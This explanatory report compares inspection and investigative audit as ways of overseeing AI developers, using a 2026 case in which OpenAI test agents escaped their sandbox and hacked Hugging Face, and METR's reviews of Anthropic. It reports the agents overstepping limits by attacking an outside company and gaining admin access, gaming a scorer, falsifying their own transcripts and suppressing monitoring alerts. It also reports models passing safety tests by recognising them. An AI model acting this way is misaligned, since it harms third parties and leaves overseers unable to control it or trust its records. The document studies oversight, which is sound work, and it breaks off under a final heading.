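# Inspection and investigative audit as ways of overseeing AI developers' safety practices

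## What inspection and investigative audit are

Inspection and investigative audit are two ways for outsiders to review how an AI developer handles safety. "AI developer" here means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains its own large models. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards around them, monitor the models' behavior and investigate when something goes wrong. Nearly all of this work happens inside the company, and outsiders mostly know what the company chooses to publish.

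A developer knows far more about its models, incidents and safeguards than anyone trying to check on them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that readers of a published test result often cannot tell under what conditions the company ran the test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad finding. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, since a full account of a safeguard also helps people who want to get past it. Brundage and colleagues expect inside information to matter more over time, partly because a developer may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where no test of the public product can reach them. Governments are in little better position to check on developers. The usual case for private oversight, as described in AI Frontiers' essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, starts from the premise that legislators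 and agencies understand these systems less well than the labs do.

An inspection is an outside review, usually by agreement, intended mainly to help an organisation find and fix weaknesses. An investigative audit is an outside review that tests the organisation's statements against records, witnesses and samples, usually with a legal power to demand all three. "Investigative audit" is a convenient label for a range of practices, including a regulator's enforcement inquiry, a prosecutor's demand for documents and a forensic review of a company's books.

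Ordinary usage differs from these definitions. Bogen looked at what were probably hundreds of assessment efforts and reported in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) that people use "audit", "red teaming" and "evaluation" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can legally enter drug factories and examine their records, usually without notice. Its *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) calls this an inspection, but by the definitions above it is closer to an investigative audit. The "audits" that Brundage and colleagues propose involve active collaboration with the company and a chance to fix problems before publication, so the lighter ones are closer to inspection.

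### Six differences

| | Inspection | Investigative audit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find weaknesses and get them fixed | Establish whether the organisation's statements are true |
| Right of entry | Invitation or contract | Legal power, with a penalty for refusal |
| Who sets the scope | Both sides, mostly in advance | The reviewer, who can widen it as evidence comes in |
| How the reviewer checks statements | Starts from them, then compares systems, staff and documents that the organisation makes available | Treats them as unproven and looks for evidence that the organisation did not select |
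| Who sees the findings | Management first, then the public as far as the agreement allows | The authority behind the review, and often the public, without the organisation's consent |
| What follows a bad finding | Recommendations and follow-up | A penalty, a court case or a public correction |

These are pure types. "Scope" means the events, systems, period and questions that a review may cover.

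Much of the table follows from whether the reviewer has a right of entry. An invited reviewer has to bargain over scope and publication, because the host can decline to sign or can invite someone else next time. A reviewer with compulsory power, meaning a legal power to demand documents, testimony or entry, has much less need to bargain. A subpoena, which orders someone to hand over documents or testify, is a familiar example. Bogen describes a trade-off: the most independent reviewers, who have no contract with the organisation and may be openly adversarial, often lack the access they need to verify anything. Compulsory power is one way around this, because it gives access to reviewers the organisation would have kept out.

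Leicht, in *send them in*, predicts that if government security experts joined a lab's chat channel, staff would stop talking there. He argues instead for private evaluators with government backing. Staff would tell more to evaluators they already know, but Leicht concedes that this familiarity also raises the risk of capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the interests of the organisation it reviews. Payment can also lead to capture, and AI Frontiers objects to schemes in which developers select and pay the bodies that certify them.

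*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for inspecting an AI developer using embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems or staff. The evaluators and the developer would agree on access before the work starts, along with a procedure for requesting more. Evaluators would then test the systems directly, talk to the people who run them and read internal documents, checking each source against the others. For instance, a written procedure may describe a review step that staff have quietly dropped, which an evaluator could learn only from the staff.

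Charnock and colleagues consider publication options ranging from complete silence to a detailed report, including an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings. They recommend a stricter arrangement, in which evaluators would publish in detail at least every quarter and keep editorial control. This amounts to a publication right, the right to publish findings without the developer's approval. The developer would have only a narrow right of redaction, meaning the removal of sensitive information before publication. They also want escalation, a move to stronger measures when a problem goes unfixed. Serious concerns would go to the board and eventually to a government body. These recommendations share much with the right-hand column of the table, but the developer still decides whether to host the review.

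Brundage and colleagues rank reviews on four "assurance levels" according to how thoroughly the auditors check a company. In a first-level review, which typically takes a few weeks, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and can catch glaring gaps between its policies and its documentation. At the second level, they spend months rerunning a sample of the company's own tests and interviewing staff across departments, but they still assume that nobody is deceiving them. The third level is a multi-year engagement with full access to every model, and would catch most concealment. Only the fourth is designed to rule out deliberate deception, using tamper-evident logs, unannounced visits and several audit teams that share no dependencies. Their very rough cost estimates range from $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level review up to several million dollars a year for the top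 two levels. In January 2026, they considered those top two levels not yet feasible.

Inspection mostly belongs on the first two levels. An investigative auditor has to allow for deception from the start. Without the technology that the upper levels require, the auditor relies on legal power instead.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests its models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep a model off the internet and away from the company's other systems. The developer announces that it detected every sandbox escape last quarter, and its incident log lists 14 escapes in 4,000 test runs. Such a claim is worth checking. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported security incidents during its own testing that it did not notice at first.

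An inspector would begin by asking how detection works, including what counts as an escape, which environments the monitor covers, who receives alerts overnight, and whether an engineer could go through the most recent case step by step. With the developer's consent, the inspector would then stage escapes, perhaps 20 of them. If the monitor caught 17 and missed three, all in an older group of environments that nobody had connected to it, the inspector would recommend connecting them, making one named person responsible for alerts, and repeating the test in two months.

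How those recommendations are handled matters as much as what they say. CIGIE's *Quality Standards for Inspection and Evaluation* (2020), the inspection rulebook for the watchdog offices of US federal agencies, requires inspectors to get written agreement or disagreement on each recommendation, along with the planned correction, and then to track progress. If this works, the developer ends up with a better monitor.

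The inspector still cannot say whether the monitor missed any real escapes last quarter. The three missed drills show only that it could have. A perfect score would not have ruled out missed escapes either, because a monitor that misses one escape in ten would still catch all 20 staged ones about 12% of the time.

An investigative auditor would first question the word "every". The incident log cannot prove that nothing was missed, because it contains only what the developer detected. Financial auditors know this problem. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, separates the risk of drawing too small a sample from the risk of choosing the wrong procedure. Its example of the second risk is confirming the customer debts in a company's books, which cannot be relied on to reveal debts that the books omit.

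The auditor therefore needs records that exist whether or not anyone noticed an escape. The auditor first demands the full list of test runs, the raw network logs and the security team's messages, and orders the developer to delete nothing. The auditor then draws 300 runs at random from the 3,986 that are absent from the incident log and reads the network traffic of each. A clean sample would not rule out undetected escapes. If there were 38 among the 3,986 runs, a random draw of 300 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. Because escapes are too rare for random sampling alone, the auditor also compares the traffic of all 4,000 runs with the addresses that each test allowed, and examines every mismatch.

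The auditor then cross-checks the log against traffic records from the company that rents the developer its servers, since the developer could not have edited those records. CIGIE's standards make the general point that evidence from an independent source may be more reliable than evidence from the inspected organisation. The auditor also questions engineers separately, asking each one about escapes that were never logged and whether anyone changed the definition of "escape" during the quarter.

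One run with forbidden outside traffic and no log entry would refute the claim. Investigators would then ask who knew, because an honest mistake and a deliberate omission have very different legal consequences. The investigation might end without any improvement to the monitor itself.

### Reviewing a model and reviewing an organisation

Most outside testing of advanced AI has been model evaluation rather than inspection or investigative audit. In an evaluation, testers give a model tasks, usually over a remote connection, and measure what it can do or tends to do. In the invented case, an evaluation could show how often the model tries to break out of a sandbox and how often it succeeds. Testing the model would not reveal whether anyone at the company would notice, because that depends on the monitor, the staffing and what people do with an alert.

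Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole company by a test of one part. They describe four ways to make it:

- A developer runs many models at once, and outsiders may test the best-behaved one.
- The developer may change the set-up after the test, say by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool.
- Components that are safe separately can combine badly, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window carries it out as one step in a long automated task.
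- The public product may be well defended while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, sit on a poorly protected server. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

Their remedy is to examine a company's models and systems together with its computing hardware and its governance, meaning who decides what and under which incentives. Leicht adds that some of the most serious risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, so a review that waits for a finished product happens long after those decisions are made.

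Inspection and investigative audit do not replace model evaluation, which either kind of reviewer may use as one tool among several. Internal audit also examines the organisation, but the audit team answers to the company it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that developers build such teams to give boards and regulators more confidence in safety controls.

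### Forms of resistance

Resistance is anything a reviewed organisation does to limit what a review learns or publishes. It takes six main forms, here in rough order of severity, with the invented developer as the culprit:

1. Delay. The developer takes six weeks to produce logs that its own engineers search every day.
2. Narrowed scope. It agrees to a review of the monitor but keeps the older test environments out of it.
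3. Selective disclosure. It hands over 14 incident files and leaves out the messages in which engineers argue about a fifteenth.
4. Pressure on staff. Managers sit in on interviews, or let it be known that talking to the reviewer is bad for a career.
5. False statements. An executive tells the reviewer that there was no fifteenth case.
6. Refusal. The developer locks the door or ignores a demand for records.

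The FDA has had to draw these lines fairly precisely because US law penalizes crossing them. If a drug factory delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses entry, the law deems its drugs adulterated, even if nobody has found a fault in them. The FDA's examples of delay include leaving an investigator in a conference room without the necessary documents for an unreasonable time. It also accepts reasonable explanations, such as a request so large that the records take time to compile, or a rule that visitors put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area. The same allowance seems fair for AI developers. A company that checks an evaluator's notes for trade secrets is not necessarily resisting, though it may be if it takes months or removes embarrassing material.

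Selective disclosure can damage a review more than outright refusal because it may leave no trace. Refusal is visible, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference from it when the company has no adequate justification. To counter selective disclosure, they suggest sampling logs at random, comparing a company's public and private documents, giving whistleblowers protected channels and rewards, and accounting for computing power, which could expose an undisclosed model.

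Staff may also withhold information without any pressure from management. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators, or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. A review with a known date also gives the company time to tidy its documents. Unannounced visits would help, but they are hard to arrange when a developer needs time to vet visitors and set up secure access, and a company that takes part voluntarily may refuse them.

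Real oversight bodies mix the two types. METR, a research organisation and the most active outside evaluator of AI developers, enters by invitation, yet Leicht considers it the closest existing thing to a full embedded evaluator and investigator combined. The inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, a US government watchdog, carries out both audits and inspections, and its *quality standards* page describes a separate rulebook for each. CIGIE's *Quality Standards* page lists another for investigations. Under CIGIE's inspection standards, inspectors who suspect fraud must promptly tell their supervisors, who decide whether to refer the matter to investigators.

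## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach: an invited investigation and a state subpoena

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to study what the agents had done. This review was an inspection, although the researchers borrowed some techniques from auditing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena and then sued. His investigation was at least intended as an investigative audit. Because both reviews dealt with the same company and many of the same events, they can be compared fairly directly.

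### The incident

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself over many steps. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of test tasks that measures how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work offline and alone. But about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

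Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The activity inside Hugging Face's systems lasted about two and a half days. The company said the agents reached no customer content except five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its own part in it on 21 July. According to two accounts, OpenAI discovered its part only through contact with Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes the discovery based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked, learned that they had already been revoked,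 and so realized that its own agents were the attackers. California's lawyers said that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood and joined them under a contract with METR. The three planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They instead spent six days there over three visits, largely because they kept raising questions about the data.

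For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's run, including its actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI chose these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is a sensible way to find attackers but can easily miss agents that used the message board for something else. After Wijk and colleagues noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for any agent that had interacted with the main message board and shared 1,196 transcripts. The two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts in total. OpenAI also supplied a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth.

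To check how complete the data was, the researchers then drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the researchers could read only a little over 90% of that activity. An investigative auditor would make the same kind of check, but it is weaker here because OpenAI supplied both the board messages and the transcripts.

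Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and three people could not read even a small fraction of that in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI switched off some of the model's safeguards for them and eventually raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free usage that the researchers valued at roughly $400,000.

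The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described how an agent had tried to slip a malicious change into Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was malicious or deceptive. Wijk and colleagues expected that other errors remained. They also could not rule out that the model had lied to them, since it had "cooperated extensively" with other agents in activity it had recognised as unwanted. They judged that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI.

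### What the researchers learned

The most useful finding, from Wijk and colleagues, was that the agents' motive was stranger than first thought. In late July the usual story was that they had broken in to steal the answers to their test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarized OpenAI's first account that way, and Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were after reference solutions.

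Perhaps 30% to 40% of ExploitGym tasks are accidentally impossible to solve in the intended way, because such tasks are hard to write and the weakness the agent should exploit does not actually allow it. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours they had a method that produced the right answer to any task. They mostly held back from using it, and their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had reached the answer by the wrong route. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the simple cheat would probably have worked.

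Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents already had the answers, so the attack's main purpose seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have helped much, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

Wijk and colleagues also described how the agents organised themselves. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the work assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had taken on work that traced back to it. Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to gather information for the others. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

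Many agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, though all the cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot. The researchers found no sign of larger-scale falsification, but acknowledged that a good enough forgery might leave no trace in a transcript. Auditors normally worry that management has altered the records, but reviewers here also had to consider whether the software under investigation had done so.

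### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so in practice the researchers studied one week. They answered seven agreed questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid anything. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's handling of its internal investigation, and its planned fixes.

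One of those exclusions weakened the evidence for the week in scope. OpenAI had said in its Black Hat talk that by 19 July agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held the message board. Agents could have used those permissions to edit or delete messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from those days to check. They thought it unlikely that the board had been altered in a way that mattered, but they could not rule it out.

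The researchers' right to publish was also weak. They could always describe the general scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the report, and the researchers paraphrased the rest. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The researchers stated at the top of the published report that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

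OpenAI also commented on more than redactions, and the researchers changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledged feeling pressure because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and they did not want to make other developers regret inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this affected some judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Such incentives can lead to capture, though it would be unfair to call this case capture.

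A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for imposing tight terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter used the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, as a comparison. They argued that if OpenAI would not voluntarily give a neutral party that level of access and editorial independence, lawmakers should consider requiring it for incidents above a certain severity.

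The researchers still benefited greatly from OpenAI's goodwill. Staff were forthcoming, and several went outside the agreed period to mention that the models had been improvising unauthorized message boards since at least May. They might not have told this to a reviewer they distrusted, which is one reason OpenAI's later dismissal of staff who had worked with METR drew attention.

### What OpenAI reported about itself

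OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day the outside researchers published theirs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's report as 37 pages and the researchers' as 91. OpenAI's report covers much that the other leaves out, including missed warnings, failed safeguards and planned fixes.

Some of this was embarrassing for OpenAI. In late May, an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet from their test environment, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also gained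 administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

The company also said it would restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and run its safety benchmarks on models it did not plan to release. If monitoring found a problem, staff would get an alert within 30 minutes, and work would pause automatically if the problem remained unresolved, the security news site CyberScoop reported.

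OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* said that the company had engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and that the METR and Redwood assessment had informed its own analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

METR and Redwood, the outside investigators, reviewed a model's behavior in great depth but hardly reviewed the organisation, leaving OpenAI to investigate itself. An inspector of safety practices would probably start by asking who saw the May warning and why the evaluation continued after the June alert. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complained that OpenAI's report contained essentially no direct quotation of the models' reasoning or its employees' reasoning. METR and Redwood could partly fill the gap on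 the models' reasoning, but they had no mandate to investigate the employees'.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

About a week after OpenAI's announcement in July, METR proposed a standing procedure for incidents like this. According to The Decoder, it wanted AI companies to systematically log agent misbehavior and select the most serious cases for deeper investigation. Investigators would ask which "motives" drove the misbehavior and how the company's training and deployment of the model had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct the investigation, or at least review it. METR also had other incidents in mind. Anthropic had reported agents escaping test environments to cheat, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

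The August investigation met about half of this standard. Wijk and colleagues explained in detail what the agents were trying to do, but they could not explain where the tendency came from, because training was mostly out of scope. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents so readily took assignments from a stranger on a message board. The three researchers recorded the remark but could not pursue it. The only information outsiders had about causes in training was OpenAI's admission that it had sometimes rewarded the wrong behavior.

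### California investigates and sues

Bonta announced a formal investigation into the incident in September, and his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes a much broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models. The department also asked the public for information.

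Alabama used this power against OpenAI before California did. In August, the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed the company under the state's deceptive trade practices law, ordering it to appear and bring documents.

OpenAI's first response was friendly. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to giving Bonta's office information about the incident and the steps it had taken since, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California sued about seven weeks later, on 16 November.

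The 31-page complaint, California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal formula for things that a party believes but has yet to prove. There are two claims:

- Unfair competition. California law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that this was misleading. It also alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorization.
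- Public nuisance. This is an old legal category for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with a computer on the internet at risk, and that this risk outweighs the social value of the tests.

The first claim is very close to the definition of an investigative audit, because California compared public statements about safeguards with what happened. Nobody had asked METR and Redwood to check whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true.

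The state wants an injunction (a court order to change how OpenAI operates) and an order to end the alleged nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reported that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The penalties could be trivial. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, they would total $400,000, about the value of the free AI usage that METR and Redwood received. A court might instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger figure, but the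 injunction still looks like the more serious threat.

### Eighty incidents and twenty-seven

The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK, citing the complaint, reported that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit.

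The count of 80 comes from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the cases one by one. They were not all cyberattacks; "loss of control" could cover anything from a stray internet connection to the Hugging Face attack. Bonta blurred this a little by calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Even so, the gap between the two numbers is large. Some of it may have an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI still reviewing older activity or considering many of the cases too minor to publish. Checking this would require the full list, and the state alleges that OpenAI would not provide detailed information about it.

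The state says OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation, answering the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, which described selected incidents in general terms. If this account is accurate, it is a clear case of selective disclosure. But it gives only one side of an unfinished exchange between lawyers, and it was written to persuade a judge.

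OpenAI disputes this account. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the breach, including detailed technical reports and an independent one, and would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That is a fair point about the industry, given METR's record of incidents at other companies, but it does not address the allegation about the missing list. No court has ruled on the dispute.

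### Which facts were new

Much of the complaint restates what others had already published. The table traces some of its main allegations to earlier sources.

| Allegation | Earlier public source |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Wijk and colleagues, in August |
| The attack lasted about two and a half days | Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| OpenAI missed warning signs in the weeks before | OpenAI's August report, as covered by The Next Web |
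| Agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI | OpenAI's Black Hat talk and August report |
| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts | OpenAI, in early October, according to the Associated Press |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | None; OpenAI had told the attorney general's office |

The first row comes from the invited investigation. Hugging Face and OpenAI published the information in the next four without a court order. The state also cites incidents involving the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, and it credits OpenAI and third parties with identifying incidents of this kind.

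That leaves the figure of more than 80 as the main new fact, and it is hard to say whether California compelled OpenAI to disclose it. The California Department of Justice's description of what OpenAI handed over in response to the subpoenas does not obviously include the count. OpenAI may have given the number in a letter or a meeting. If so, the disclosure was voluntary only in a narrow sense, because the office that received it was investigating OpenAI and could take the company to court. The threat of compulsion probably helped, but according to the state, it was not enough to get the details behind the number.

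The complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, also alleges that an agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and accessed an outside chatbot, after OpenAI had introduced what it called security hardening. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had promised alerts within 30 minutes and automatic pauses for unresolved problems. If the allegation is true, detection worked, but the automatic pause either failed or was not yet running on that system. The timings must have come from OpenAI originally, though it is unclear whether the company volunteered them. A follow-up inspection could have caught this failure, but checking OpenAI's fixes was never part of METR and Redwood's job.

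### Comparing the two

The invited researchers moved much faster than California. They arrived eight days after OpenAI's announcement and published about four weeks later. California served its subpoena roughly ten weeks after the announcement and sued after almost seventeen weeks.

The invited researchers also got much more access than the state did, even though the state had the legal power to compel disclosure. In under three weeks, OpenAI gave three researchers over a thousand unredacted transcripts and access to its staff. The state says it got a few dozen redacted messages and some blog posts in the seven weeks between the subpoena and the lawsuit. The difference is probably due to the terms of each review. METR and Redwood had accepted the scope OpenAI set and its control over what they could publish. Bonta's office could use anything it received as evidence against the company, so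 OpenAI's lawyers had every reason to hand over as little as the law allowed.

California's inquiry had a broader scope than the researchers' investigation. It could cover any incident at OpenAI, at any time, as well as what the company had told the public. The researchers were asking about only one of more than 80 losses of control, so they could have spent another six days on the message board without learning about the others.

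Neither review has so far forced OpenAI to change anything. OpenAI acknowledged that Wijk and colleagues informed its thinking, but it made its fixes voluntarily and could drop them. A judge could make such fixes binding and order OpenAI to produce the records that the state says the company withheld, but California does not yet have a ruling that does either.

The two reviews may also affect each other. California built much of its case from material that OpenAI had published or had let outsiders publish. The researchers worried that even a critical report might discourage other developers from inviting them in, and a lawsuit that quotes such reports could discourage them far more. On the other hand, voluntary disclosure was already incomplete before anyone sued. It had produced a very detailed account of one incident, but OpenAI had published only 27 incidents and kept quiet about more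 than 50.

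## METR's reviews inside Anthropic

METR has carried out a series of reviews at Anthropic since 2025, whereas its six days at OpenAI covered a single incident. In October 2026, six METR staff began working inside Anthropic, with company laptops and access to internal systems. This work is the fullest inspection of an AI developer so far, and probably the best evidence of what the cooperative approach can achieve.

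### METR's money and METR's access

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, where she says she was one of the most openly critical employees. METR began as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. It had 20 staff when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in 2024.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it accepts access to their models and free usage. Its money comes from individual donors, philanthropies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

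METR could stay in business without a fee from Anthropic. But it cannot study an unreleased model or an internal incident log without the company's permission, and much of its most valuable work depends on such access. METR is open about this dependence in its report on four companies in 2026.

### Reviewing the risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's reviewers read a fuller version than the public gets and judge whether the argument is sound.

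The first review, in October 2025, covered sabotage, meaning the risk that a model secretly works against the people using it. METR agreed that this risk was very low and judged that Anthropic's redactions to the public report were justified on balance. METR asked staff follow-up questions in writing and in interviews, and one of these questions helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. An adversarial reviewer might have struggled to find this miscommunication, since nobody was hiding it.

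The next two reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It disagreed most with Anthropic about the company's tests for bad behavior, which a model might pass because it recognises that it is being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

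In May, METR (2026) published a review of a different argument, that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had based this argument partly on a survey of its own staff. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model.

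The reviewers could also use the material Anthropic had given them for the March review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a version of the sabotage report with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions about it.

Both times METR reviewed a report, Anthropic then prepared revisions to it. METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions, and told readers to rely on the review of the original. This rule is sensible because if METR had published only the review of the revised version, Anthropic could have corrected its mistakes in private, and nobody outside would have known how good its unaided work was.

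In a three-week exercise in early 2026, a METR staff member also tested some of Anthropic's defenses directly and found weaknesses in its internal monitoring and security (METR, 2026). Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

### Four companies, each free to leave

METR then assessed several developers at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally.

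METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down, and it expected that to change substantially within months. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days organising an attack on Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing. METR's assessment looks good in hindsight, since this was roughly the kind of event it had described.

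The terms were weak, though. METR prepared a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use. Until it had approved any of that information, a company could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not announce the departure. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

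The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledged that its need for good relations had shaped the process. It had offered the silent exit for that reason, and had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, though a customer or a legislator might want them.

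A company with a serious problem could have used these terms to protect itself completely. None of the four companies left, which is mildly reassuring about them.

### An incident that turned up in the paperwork

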